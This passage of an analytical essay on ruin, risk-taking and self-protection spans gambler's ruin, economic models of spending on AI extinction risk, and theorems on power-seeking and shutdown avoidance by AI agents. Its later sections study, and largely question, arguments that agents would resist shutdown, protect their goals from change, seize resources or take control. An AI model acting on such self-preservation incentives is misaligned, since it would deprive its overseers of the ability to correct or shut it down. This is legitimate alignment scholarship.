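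They add that without the option of asking for detail, a designer could not rule out the disaster at low budgets. That isn't quite true in the one-round case, where the designer could make the moderate answer best by giving the assistant a small positive reward when the user is dissatisfied, but not when the user is very dissatisfied. This design is hardly better, though, because the assistant would be rewarded for some of its own failures.

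A designer could also make the agent plan further ahead. The number of extra rounds needed is roughly proportional to the value of continuing divided by the safer action's survival advantage. But planning further ahead can make a reckless agent too cautious, like the assistant that asks for more detail eleven times in a row. A larger starting budget avoids both problems in this example, because the assistant then has something to lose and can survive an occasional dissatisfied user. All these remedies assume that the designer knows the odds and that the agent plans perfectly.

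### Bold play

Taking a large risk can also be the best way to survive. The gambler who had £100 and needed £200 for an operation did better with smaller bets when the chance of winning each bet was 60%. If the chance is only 40%, larger bets are better. The table shows the chance of reaching £200 before going broke for a gambler who always bets the same amount.

| Stake | Chance of success if each bet wins 40% of the time | Average total staked in that game | Chance of success if each bet wins 60% of the time |
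|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | effectively 0 | £500 | effectively 100% |
| £10 | 1.7% | £483 | 98.3% |
| £50 | 31% | £192 | 69% |
| £100 | 40% | £100 | 60% |

In the 40% game, every pound staked loses 20p on average. If the gambler stakes a total of S on average before stopping, the average final amount is 100 − 0.2S. The gambler finishes with either £200 or nothing, so this average must also equal 200 times the chance of success. The chance of success is therefore

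(100 − 0.2S)/200,

and the best strategy is the one that stakes the least in total. Small bets keep the gambler in the casino for longer and give the unfavourable odds more time to work.

Under bold play, the gambler stakes everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. A gambler with £150 would therefore stake £50, and would have a 64% chance of success in the 40% game. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved in their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must* that no strategy gives a better chance of reaching the target when bets pay even money and win less than half the time (recounted in Schweinsberg, 2018, *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*). At exactly 50%, bold play is as good as any other strategy.

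The result still holds under some changes to the game. At even money, bold play remains best if the gambler prefers to reach the target sooner or if the target rises with inflation. In the inflation case, Chen et al. describe reaching the target as surviving in *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos*. Bold play may not be best if the chance of winning depends on the gambler's fortune. If the casino limits each bet to 1/n of the target, where n is a whole number of at least 3, betting as much as the limit allows is still best. But Schweinsberg proved that this fails for every limit that is an irrational fraction of the target. For some fortunes, a slightly smaller bet leaves the gambler better placed to recover after a loss.

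When the odds favour the gambler, the smallest possible bets are best. *Timid Play is Optimal When the Trials are Favorable* shows that if the casino sets no minimum bet, the gambler can bring the chance of success as close to 100% as desired.

Bold play depends on both bad odds and a need to reach the target. A gambler in the 40% game who only wanted the most money on average would not bet at all. The gambler who needs the operation bets everything because they will die whether they keep the £100 or lose it.

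### Ruin compared with what?

In each of these cases, what the agent will risk depends on how continuing compares with ruin. The same comparison explains the result by Martin and colleagues described in the first section, in which adding a constant to every reward turned a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one.

Suppose an agent will receive a reward of 1 in each of the next nine rounds if it survives, and ruin is worth zero. Someone offers it a bonus now for accepting a 10% risk of ruin. The risk lowers its expected future reward by 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so it should accept any bonus larger than 0.9. The table shows what happens if a designer adds the same constant to every round's reward but leaves ruin at zero.

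| Constant added | Value of the nine later rounds | Smallest bonus for accepting a 10% risk of ruin |
|---|---|---|
| +9 | 90 | 9 |
| 0 | 9 | 0.9 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −9 | −0.9 |

In the last row, the agent would give up as much as 0.9 to take the risk. If the designer also gave the ruined state a reward in every round and shifted that reward by the same amount, the agent's choices would not change.

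Survival therefore has no value of its own to a reward maximizer. Even among equally capable and patient agents, the value of continuing minus the value of ruin can be large, small or negative. Any argument that nearly all agents would protect themselves must assume something about this difference.

Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a safety mechanism. An agent that received only negative rewards would destroy itself once it could, before it improved itself to a dangerous level. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be hazardous, and that its designers would have to give it a safe way to end its existence. The agent would have no reason to prefer the safe way if a more destructive one were quicker.

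Martin and colleagues also found that AIXI, their model of an ideal learning agent, can become overconfident by surviving, as a furniture maker in a dangerous building would after many lucky years without a fire. They proved that if AIXI keeps surviving, its estimate of the risk along the path it follows falls to zero, whatever the true risk. Only dying could give the agent evidence that its estimate was too low, and it can't learn once it is dead. The effect is limited to risks the agent takes, so an agent that always stays away from a cliff edge gains no evidence that jumping would be safe.

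## What do models with real numbers recommend for whole societies?

Economists can estimate the gap in value between continuing and ruin, which in theory can be any size, from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. US government agencies value an average American life at about $10 million. Annual consumption is about $56,000 per person, so the remaining life of an average American, who is about 40, is worth roughly 180 years of consumption. That is far more than the 40 or so years of consumption the person has left, because an extra dollar this year buys something minor, while an extra year of life brings food and shelter as well as luxuries.

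### A single decade of danger

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, used this value of life to ask what present-day people should pay to lower the risk that AI kills everyone. In the model, they divide an income y between consumption c and safety spending x. At the end of a period of about ten years, they die with probability δ(x). If they survive, the rest of their lives is worth V, which a factor β discounts to the present. They maximize

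u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · βV, where c + x = y.

At the best level of spending, the utility of another dollar of consumption equals the extra chance of survival that the dollar buys, multiplied by βV. If s is the share of income spent on safety and ε is the elasticity of protection, this condition becomes

s/(1 − s) = ε · δ · βV/(u′(c)c).

The last factor is the value of future life, measured in years of consumption. This is the allocation rule, except that a higher risk now calls for more spending because the danger comes only once. When a danger recurred every year, its level cancelled out because a more dangerous world also left a shorter future to protect. With what Jones considers low values for the three factors (an elasticity of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years' consumption), the best share to spend on protection is about 1.8%.

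The full model starts from a 1% risk, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable half. The marginal utility of consumption is inversely proportional to the square of consumption, and the welfare of future generations has zero weight. Jones found that the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP in every year of the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The next table shows how this result changes when one input changes.

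| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts, equal in size to the present one | 29.5% |

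Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar costs more than it gains. Let ξ be the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T the length of the period in years, and W the value of eliminating all the removable risk, in years of GDP. Jones's condition for zero spending is approximately

ξ · T · W < 1.

In the baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It falls below one if spending is a fifth as effective, if a fifth as much of the risk can be removed, or if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

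Jones then ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the removable part of that risk from none to all, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the best share was zero in only 13%.

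As a benchmark, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones doesn't claim this was the right amount, and the pandemic was much shorter than a decade.

### Ten years of costs

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the value of life it assumes. Each person gives up about $8,800 a year for ten years, or $88,000 in total, to lower their risk of death by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000. The mismatch arises because the March 2025 draft measures future life in single years of consumption but counts a ten-year sacrifice as if it lasted one year. Jones's July 2025 slides keep the same calibration.

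When all ten years are counted, the best share is zero in the baseline and every other row of the table except the last, where it is about 3%. Spending anything is worthwhile in roughly a sixth of the simulated cases, or about half if the risk can be as high as 10%.

This weakens the claim that a 1% risk justifies large spending, but not the argument for large spending if the risk is higher. With the costs counted in full, the best share is 8.3% for a risk of 5% and 15.8% for a risk of 10%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) also weighed the economic benefits of AI against the risk of extinction and concluded that stronger safeguards are needed.

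### Safety as a luxury

An earlier paper by Jones, which the slides summarize, shows that the risk people would accept from AI depends heavily on how fast the value of extra consumption declines. If AI raised economic growth to 10% a year but carried a one-time risk of killing everyone, people with logarithmic utility would accept a risk of up to 33%. If the value of extra consumption fell two or three times as fast (η = 2 or 3, in the notation used for gamblers), they would accept at most 2%. If AI also halved the death rate from other causes, they would accept about 25% even at η = 3, because they would be trading one risk of death for another.

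This declining value also gives societies a reason to buy more safety as they grow richer. Aschenbrenner (2019) built an early model of this effect in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) replaced it with a simpler one in a paper of the same name, which they later revised again (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025).

In the 2024 model, technology A grows at a constant rate and sets the most that society can consume. A planner gives up a share s of this for safety, for example by banning a dangerous product or paying for disease monitoring. The yearly hazard is

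h = k · A^a · (1 − s)^b,

where k, a and b are constants. Better technology raises the hazard and sacrifice lowers it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that b is greater than a, which means that a society could always make itself safer by holding consumption steady and putting all its gains from new technology into safety. If b were no greater than a, only a fall in consumption towards zero could prevent catastrophe.

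The example uses a = 1, b = 2, η = 1.5, growth of 2% a year and a discount rate of 2%. It starts in 1949 and puts the present hazard at about 0.1% a year. The planner spends nothing on safety today because the gain would be smaller than the consumption given up. Giving up 1% of consumption would cut the hazard by about 2%, or 0.002 percentage points. The future is worth about 200 years of present consumption, so that cut is worth about 0.4% of a year's consumption.

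About 25 years later, the hazard has risen to nearly 0.18% and the future is worth about 280 years of consumption, so the same sacrifice just breaks even. A century after that, the planner gives up about 70% of potential consumption, but people still consume about twice as much as when the sacrifices began. By then the hazard has fallen to 0.11%. Economists call such a rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have described the same pattern in pollution.

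### When survival becomes possible

Once the planner spends anything on safety, the best share satisfies

C^(1 − η) = b · h · V,

where C is consumption and V is the value of society's future. The left side is proportional to the gain from consuming 1% more, and the right side to the harm from the extra risk. If η is above 1, the left side shrinks as consumption grows, while V approaches a ceiling because utility has an upper limit. The hazard must therefore fall. Consumption grows exponentially, so the hazard eventually falls exponentially too, and the total of all future hazards is finite. In the example, society has about a 65% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe.

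Permanent survival depends on η being above 1, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider 1.5 a central estimate from the economics literature. If η is exactly 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, so the sum of the hazards grows without limit and catastrophe is certain. If η is below 1, the hazard levels off above zero, which also makes catastrophe certain.

This planner discounts the future, as Dutta and Radner's profit-maximizing firm does, yet has a good chance of lasting forever. The firm's owners value every extra pound equally, so they never want the next dividend any less, however much they have already received.

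### Growing through the danger

Slowing growth looks like the cautious choice if technology is dangerous. But when the hazard depends only on the technology a society already has, the total risk is

∫ h(A)/(dA/dt) dA.

The total hazard is the yearly hazard at each level of technology multiplied by the years spent there, summed over all levels. Advancing twice as fast halves the time at every level and so halves the total. In the example, jumping ahead ten years today would raise the chance of survival from about 65% to 65.7%. Faster growth also lets society afford safety sooner. If technology stopped advancing, the hazard would stay where it was and catastrophe would eventually be certain.

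A reader of the 2019 draft objected, in *existential risk and economic growth 1*, that a thousand-year halt should bring the hazard close to zero because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. The disagreement is about whether danger comes from having a technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk, or from developing it, which they call transition risk. If each invention carries a fixed risk no matter when it is made, faster growth doesn't change the total risk without a policy response. If hurrying makes each invention riskier, faster growth can raise the total.

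The 2025 version concludes that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may be high. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), it adds that transition risk can make this rate finite, but the rate remains positive as long as there is any state risk.

The argument also assumes that dangerous and protective technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protection improves on a fixed schedule, so that h = A/(1 + t)². Society then has about a 14% chance of surviving forever if A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, but no chance if A grows as (1 + t)^1.5.

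### Objections to the hazard function and the planner

The 2024 model only partly answers Thorstad's objection that the original model blamed consumption. It makes technology a direct source of danger, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers the objection, but the planner can still push the hazard as close to zero as desired by giving up consumption. That may be realistic for a factory that a government can close, but it is less so for a weapon design that anyone can copy. If no sacrifice could remove some constant hazard, however small, permanent survival would be impossible at any η. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set natural risks of this kind aside, citing an estimate of less than one in 870,000 a year, but a technological risk could be much larger.

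There is also no evidence for the formula at the levels of spending that matter most, since no society has given up 70% of its potential consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the example's numbers partly to make their graph clear, so their claim that wealth leads to safety is more credible than the example's dates or shares.

Treating society as one planner is a further simplification, because a company that builds a dangerous product bears the full cost of its precautions but only a small part of the harm to everyone else. In Jones's baseline, even counting costs as the draft does, an actor that cared about only a fifth of the lives at stake would spend nothing on precautions. Jones acknowledges the problem and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

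Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model competing AI firms instead. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race to build human-level AI even though each expects to be worse off if it succeeds. Giving every firm more resources always brings forward the expected arrival of human-level AI, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below that level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion about growth.

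### Sea walls or insurance

Governments also face a more ordinary form of ruin, in which disaster costs push their debt past their borrowing limit. Yokomatsu and Pflug, in *Optimal risk reduction and insurance for government infrastructure protection* (2026), applied the insurance mathematics of ruin to this problem. The government in their model can build defences that absorb the damage from each disaster up to a chosen amount, and buy insurance that pays for damage above another amount. It maximizes the expected money left for other purposes while keeping its chance of ever being ruined at or below 8%.

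The example combines data from Vanuatu, a Pacific island nation, with several assumptions. Disasters strike on average 57 times a century and cause average damage of 5.75% of GDP. The government can lose another 2.66% of GDP before it reaches its debt limit, and insurance costs 50% more than the claims it is expected to pay.

| Policy | Expected money left, per year | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|
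| No protection | 0.8% of GDP | 75% |
| Defences only, at the cheapest overall level | 2.2% of GDP | 27% |
| Defences and insurance | 1.8% of GDP | at most 8% |

The last row shows Yokomatsu and Pflug's best policy, and the other rows follow from their formulas. Under this policy, defences absorb damage of up to 6% of GDP per disaster, the government pays for the next 3%, and insurance covers the rest. The defences cost 0.7% of GDP a year and the insurance costs 1%.

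Defences pay for themselves by preventing damage, so the government would build them even if it ignored ruin. Insurance costs the government more than it pays out on average, and Yokomatsu and Pflug prove that the government buys it only when it could not otherwise meet the limit on the risk of ruin. A government with smaller reserves needs more insurance but is less able to afford the premiums.

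The 8% limit costs about 0.35% of GDP a year. If ruin meant losing all the money left for other purposes from the start, cutting its probability by 19 percentage points would be worth about 0.4% of GDP a year, so the limit would be roughly worth its cost. But a government that exceeds its debt limit can usually renegotiate and carry on. Yokomatsu and Pflug leave the consequences of default to future work, and use the 8% limit in place of a judgement about how bad they would be.

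### What drives the recommended share

| | Jones | Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Yokomatsu and Pflug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruin | Extinction, possible once | Extinction or an equally permanent loss, possible every year | Debt above a limit |
| Curvature of utility | η = 2 | η = 1.5 | None, but a limit on the chance of ruin |
| Effect of protection | Can remove half the risk | Can bring the hazard close to zero | Defences prevent damage and insurance pays for it |
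| Share in the main example | 15.8% of GDP, or zero with all ten years of costs counted | Zero now, about 70% in 125 years | 1.7% of GDP |

Curvature works differently in the two models of extinction. Jones takes the value of life from data, so curvature affects only how painful it is to give up consumption. Reducing η from 2 to 0 while keeping the value of life at $10 million would raise the baseline share from 16% to 21%. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, curvature also determines how much a year of life is worth compared with consumption, which makes it the main reason to spend on safety. Jones's $10 million also implies that a year of life is worth more than a year of consumption. If 40 years of life were worth only 40 years of consumption, Jones's baseline share would be zero even without the correction for ten years of costs.

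The effectiveness of protection matters just as much, and the evidence on it is poorer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of AI safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. Gan models a developer that must keep its monthly risk below a ceiling without falling more than a year behind schedule. If the productivity of safety research is fitted to forecasters' judgements, devoting all computing power to it would halve the hazard every 2.9 months, and the developer needs nearly six halvings. If the research were less than 57% as productive as this estimate, no division of resources could meet both requirements.

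## What do theorems about power-seeking prove about the strength of the incentive?

Every protection share recommended so far has depended on what the agent values and how well its protection works. Supporters of the instrumental convergence thesis, however, hope to predict an agent's behaviour while knowing almost nothing about its goals.

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would, by default, have incentives to preserve themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) illustrates the argument with a machine that always takes the action it expects to produce the most paperclips. If the machine predicts that the universe would contain fewer paperclips without it, it has an incentive to survive.

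In 2012, Bostrom made the more general claim that certain things would make success more likely for agents with many different goals in many different situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes survival, resources, better technology, greater intelligence and keeping one's present goals.

### Useful, pursued, or pursued at any cost

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims of increasing strength. Applied to survival, they are:

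- Survival would help a wide range of agents to achieve their goals.
- A wide range of agents would pursue survival.
- A wide range of agents would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Bostrom infers that because survival would be useful to agents, they would pursue it. The inference can fail because pursuing something has drawbacks. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, similarly notes that being a billionaire would be useful, but that trying to become one would take too much time and probably fail.

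An agent may also have several goals. Thorstad (2026) points out in a companion paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, that survival can help with one goal and conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. Whether the agent pursues survival then depends on how much weight it gives each goal.

A theorem could show which option an agent prefers, how many possible agents share that preference, or how much they would give up to satisfy it. Only the last would determine the split between work and self-protection.

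### Resources across regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model a universe made up of separate regions. At each step an agent chooses an action in every region, and its resources determine which actions are available. The agent's utility depends only on the final state of the universe and is the sum of the utilities of the regions.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that, under three conditions, every optimal plan for an agent includes extracting resources from a region where people live. The conditions are that the agent doesn't care about the region, that it can act there without permanently using up any resources, and that what it gains there would let it do better elsewhere than it could without any outside resources.

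The paper's example is a universe of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or permanently disordered. The agent can burn an ordered bit to get a unit of energy, and use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. In one case, such a region contains 0, 0, 0, and a neighbouring region that the agent is indifferent to contains 1, 0, 1. If the agent uses only the bits in its own region, the best it can do is burn one to turn another into a 1, for a score of 1. If it burns all three neighbouring bits, it can turn all three of its own into 1s, for a score of 3.

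Another theorem covers an agent that does care about the other region. If nothing that happens there could change the agent's utility by as much as the extra resources would add elsewhere, every optimal plan still extracts resources. In the example the extra resources add 2, so the agent would still burn something if nothing that happened to its neighbour could change its utility by as much as 2.

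This theorem comes closer than most results in the field to measuring the strength of the incentive, because it compares what the agent gains with what it gives up. But the comparison requires knowing the agent's utilities, and the model leaves out most of the drawbacks studied in earlier sections. It assumes that the outcome of every action is certain and that the agent loses nothing through delay. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that in reality, too, an agent would give up little relative to its gains, since each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. The theorem doesn't establish this empirical claim about the Earth.

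The theorems also concern resources rather than survival. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent stands outside its universe, so they could represent its death only crudely, as an event after which its actions have no effect. To avoid that event, the agent would give up at most the difference between what it could achieve with its actions and without them, which is again the value of continued existence.

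### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* how many possible goals would favour avoiding shutdown. They represent a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to every state the agent can be in. In a simplified version of their main example, the agent stands at a junction with three exits and can't return after taking one.

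| Exit | Where the agent can spend the rest of time |
|---|---|
| Shutdown | In one state, which it can never leave |
| Left room | In state A, or moving back and forth between A and B |
| Right room | In state C or in state D |

Suppose the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, and the five states have rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in some order. Of the 120 possible orders, the right room is best in 56, the left room in 30 and shutdown in 28. The other six are ties.

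The proof uses symmetry. If a reward function makes shutdown better than the right room, swapping the rewards of shutdown and state C makes the right room better. Each reward function that favours shutdown is therefore paired with one that favours the right room, so at least as many favour the right room as favour shutdown. The right room also has state D, so additional reward functions favour it.

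The majority of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown grows with the number of options. If the agent could settle permanently in any of 999 other states, and the rewards were all different and in random order, shutdown would be best in only one case in 1,000. In the video game Pac-Man, avoiding the ghosts keeps thousands of possible futures open, while being caught leaves only the "game over" screen. Turner and colleagues conclude that most reward functions would favour staying alive, even though most look nothing like the game's actual scoring.

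This result shows how common a preference is but not how strong it is, because it counts every reward function equally. Suppose that shutdown has a reward of 100 per step, state C has 100.1 and everything else has less. An agent with these rewards counts as avoiding shutdown, but it would give up at most 0.1% of its reward in every step to do so. If state C had a reward of a million, the agent would give up nearly all of its reward to avoid shutdown, but its reward function would count the same.

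The paper does contain a measure of size, which it calls POWER. For a state s and a discount factor γ, it is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward in the present state, V* is the value of acting optimally from there, and E is an average over reward functions. POWER is therefore roughly the average reward per step that an agent could get from its future. If rewards are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent doesn't discount, POWER is 0.50 after shutdown, 0.58 in state A of the left room and 0.67 in the right room. The advantage of the right room over shutdown is an average of about a sixth of the range of possible rewards. But this figure depends on the assumed distribution of rewards, whereas the vote doesn't.

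More power can be useful on average even when most agents wouldn't pursue it. In another example, one route leads to two possible final states, and a second route leads to those two and one more. The second route has more POWER (0.75 compared with 0.67), but it is a detour for any agent that prefers one of the two shared states, so it is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

The model also draws the reward for shutdown in the same way as the reward for any other state, so shutdown may be the best state. The furniture maker, by contrast, already knows that a burnt workshop makes no chairs, and only has to decide how many chairs to give up to protect it.

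### What the discount factor does

An agent with γ = 0 cares only about its next reward. In Turner and colleagues' full diagram, there is a doorway between the junction and each room, so each of the three exits leads first to a single state. If rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, each exit is equally likely to be best, and the agent chooses shutdown a third of the time. The options inside the rooms affect its choice only if it cares about later rewards.

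Turner and colleagues prove some results for every discount factor, but these require one set of possible futures to contain an exact copy of another, including its timing. The right room contains such a copy of the left room but not of shutdown, because shutdown begins at once, while an agent going right must first pass through the doorway, which might have a very low reward.

The general result about shutdown therefore applies to γ = 1, where the agent maximizes its long-run average reward and ignores rewards it collects only along the way. Turner and colleagues show that comparisons of POWER carry over to discount factors close enough to 1. They leave to future work the connection between how many reward functions favor each option at γ = 1 and how many do at slightly lower values.

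With γ set to 1, the agent with rewards of 100 and 100.1 would give up any finite amount of reward to avoid shutdown, because a temporary loss doesn't change a long-run average. At γ = 0.99, the extra 0.1 per step is worth only 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 in total, so the agent would give up at most a tenth of one step's reward. A 1% risk per step that the agent couldn't remove would have the same effect as this discount factor. The agent would give up any amount only if we assume an endless future with no other danger in it, just as permanent protection for the furniture maker had unlimited value only without discounting or a dam.

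### Randomly drawn desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Each way the world could turn out gets a number for how much Sia desires it. The numbers are independent of one another, and each is equally likely to fall above or below a common average.

If Sia makes only one choice, between two acts, and her desires are random, she is equally likely to prefer either act, even if one keeps her alive and the other destroys her. This is again due to symmetry, because every set of desires that favours one act has an equally likely mirror image that favours the other. In the mirror image, each number that was above the average is the same distance below it, and vice versa.

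With three or more acts to choose from, Gallow finds a slight bias toward those that leave less to chance. If an act could lead to many outcomes, their values tend to average out, so its expected utility is rarely extreme. An act with a more predictable result is therefore more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. In one illustration with normally distributed desires, Sia chooses the most predictable of three acts with a probability of about 38%, the next with 33% and the least predictable with 29%. Gallow sees no general reason to think that surviving leaves less to chance than dying, and for a new and disruptive agent, surviving may leave more.

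Gallow's results are closer to those of Turner and colleagues when Sia has later choices to make. Suppose she is offered a different prize each day and the game ends when she takes one. If there are ten prizes and her desires for them are identically distributed, the first has a 10% chance of being her favourite, so she waits 90% of the time. She is also likely to protect her desires. If changing them would make her choose prize *a*, while keeping them would let her choose between *a* and *b*, she keeps them with a probability of two-thirds. Gallow considers this tendency to protect desires the best supported item on Bostrom's list, and notes that it might lead Sia to resist a shutdown intended to change hers.

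But a preference for more choices is different from a preference for survival. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive but ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If she plays and survives, she gets the same choice again. With only two rounds and normally distributed desires, she plays in the first round about 64% of the time, because playing gives her another decision.

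This result comes partly from treating death as an outcome that Sia might like. If death is instead worth 0, and the value of each outcome she survives is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, she still plays about 51% of the time. For the typical agent, the extra choice slightly outweighs a one in six risk of losing everything.

Gallow's results concern the direction of the preference and how often random agents would have it, and they show that both depend on the decision. Gallow warns that "more likely" does not mean "likely". For example, people who pick a number between one and a billion favour round numbers, but few will pick exactly 500 million.

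### Power as a range of possible futures

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) makes the strongest positive case. It defines a lottery as a set of probabilities for the possible final outcomes, and an agent's power as the range of lotteries it can bring about. A random agent has a utility function drawn without favouring any outcome. The draw rules out only complete indifference, which has probability zero.

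Tarsney proves four results about a choice between positions X and Y.

| What X offers | What a random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| Every lottery that Y offers, and others | X is more likely than Y |
| Every lottery that Y offers, with room to move away from each in every direction | X, with probability one |
| As in the first row, but only after relabelling the outcomes | X is at least as likely as Y |
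| As in the second row, but only after relabelling the outcomes | X is more likely than Y |

The proof for the second row starts with the best lottery that Y offers. Unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, it can improve this lottery by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. X is large enough to include the improved lottery.

Survival fits this definition well. A dead agent has only one lottery, whatever happens without it. A living agent could usually get almost the same lottery by doing nothing, and has many others. With some idealization, survival is therefore at least as good as death for every agent and strictly better for nearly all of them.

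The results also imply something about price. Suppose that trying to reach X carries a risk p of some bad outcome. The agent should try if

p < (u(X) − u(Y))/(u(X) − u(bad)),

where u is the highest expected utility available in each position. When X has the advantage in the second row, the right side is certain to be above zero, so the agent will accept some risk. The next table shows how much, if the bad outcome is worth 0 and the best possible outcome is worth 1.

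| Expected utility in Y | Expected utility in X | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 3% |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 89% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.30 | 1 | 70% |

The theorem guarantees only that the acceptable risk is above zero. All the figures in the last column depend on the agent's utilities.

Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. Position X lets the agent rule out one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Position Y lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 25% and leaves the rest at about 8% each. An agent that likes every outcome except one prefers X, which gives it a utility of 1 instead of 0.92. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers Y, which gives it 0.25 instead of 0.11. Which position a random agent will probably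 choose therefore depends on which type of agent is more common.

Most choices about self-protection are of this unranked kind. A furniture maker who spends 20% of the week on fire prevention is more likely to be working next year than one who spends none, but only the second can make 100 chairs this year. Neither can bring about everything the other can. Tarsney's results favour survival when it requires no sacrifice, but the protection share matters only because protection takes resources away from work.

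Prediction becomes easier if an agent could gain near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power is worth nearly 1 to every agent, whatever its goals. The value of the alternative is still unknown, and the last two rows of the table show how much it matters. An agent that expects 0.30 without power would accept a 70% risk of the worst outcome, while one that expects 0.95 would accept only 5%. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to have little predictive value in a world like the present one, where many agents limit each other and seeking power has serious drawbacks. It would have more if a single AI system had a good chance of taking control.

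### From possible goals to actual agents

Thorstad's main objection to Turner and colleagues is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on rearrangements of them. Rearranging the values of someone who would help an old woman across the street could produce someone who would rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible acts creates more rearrangements that favour crime, but doesn't make the actual person any more likely to commit a crime. Training likewise makes some goals much more probable than others.

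Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but say it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the results to cases where only some reward functions are plausible. Krakovna and Kramar go further in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), where they consider only goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that an agent that learns one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

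This is a better answer than counting all possible goals, since training doesn't select between goals that differ only in situations that never came up. But it still assumes that an agent learns a goal from its rewards. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner himself has since argued that trained systems do not generally optimize reward, which weakens any inference from optimal agents to trained ones.

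In a second objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can count sheep in many ways but which it can never leave. If the network is large enough, the symmetry argument favours entering it, and designers could retire dangerous agents by offering them Dreamland. A defender could reply that a clever agent would regard these ways of counting sheep as much the same. That seems right, but then the number of states matters only if the agent values them differently, and the theorem no longer applies to agents whose goals we don't know.

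Avoiding shutdown also falls short of disempowering humanity. Power in Turner and colleagues' sense is the ability to achieve one's goals, and Thorstad observes that an agent could seek it to save whales. Tarsney agrees that power doesn't always come at someone else's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with any suggestion, they all have absolute power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, more power for one usually means less for another. Tarsney adds that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

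That reply works for deciding whether to take precautions, but it doesn't help predict how much of its resources an agent would devote to its own survival. A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad also examines, has the same limit. Thornley considers an agent that can prevent people from pressing its shutdown button. Given six assumptions about its preferences, the agent reliably prevents the press whenever it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, so it loses nothing by the interference itself, and even the slightest preference is enough. If preventing the press instead reduced the agent's reward by 1%, an agent that gained only 0.1% by staying on would leave the button alone.

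## Do the results support the claim that almost any agent would fight to survive?

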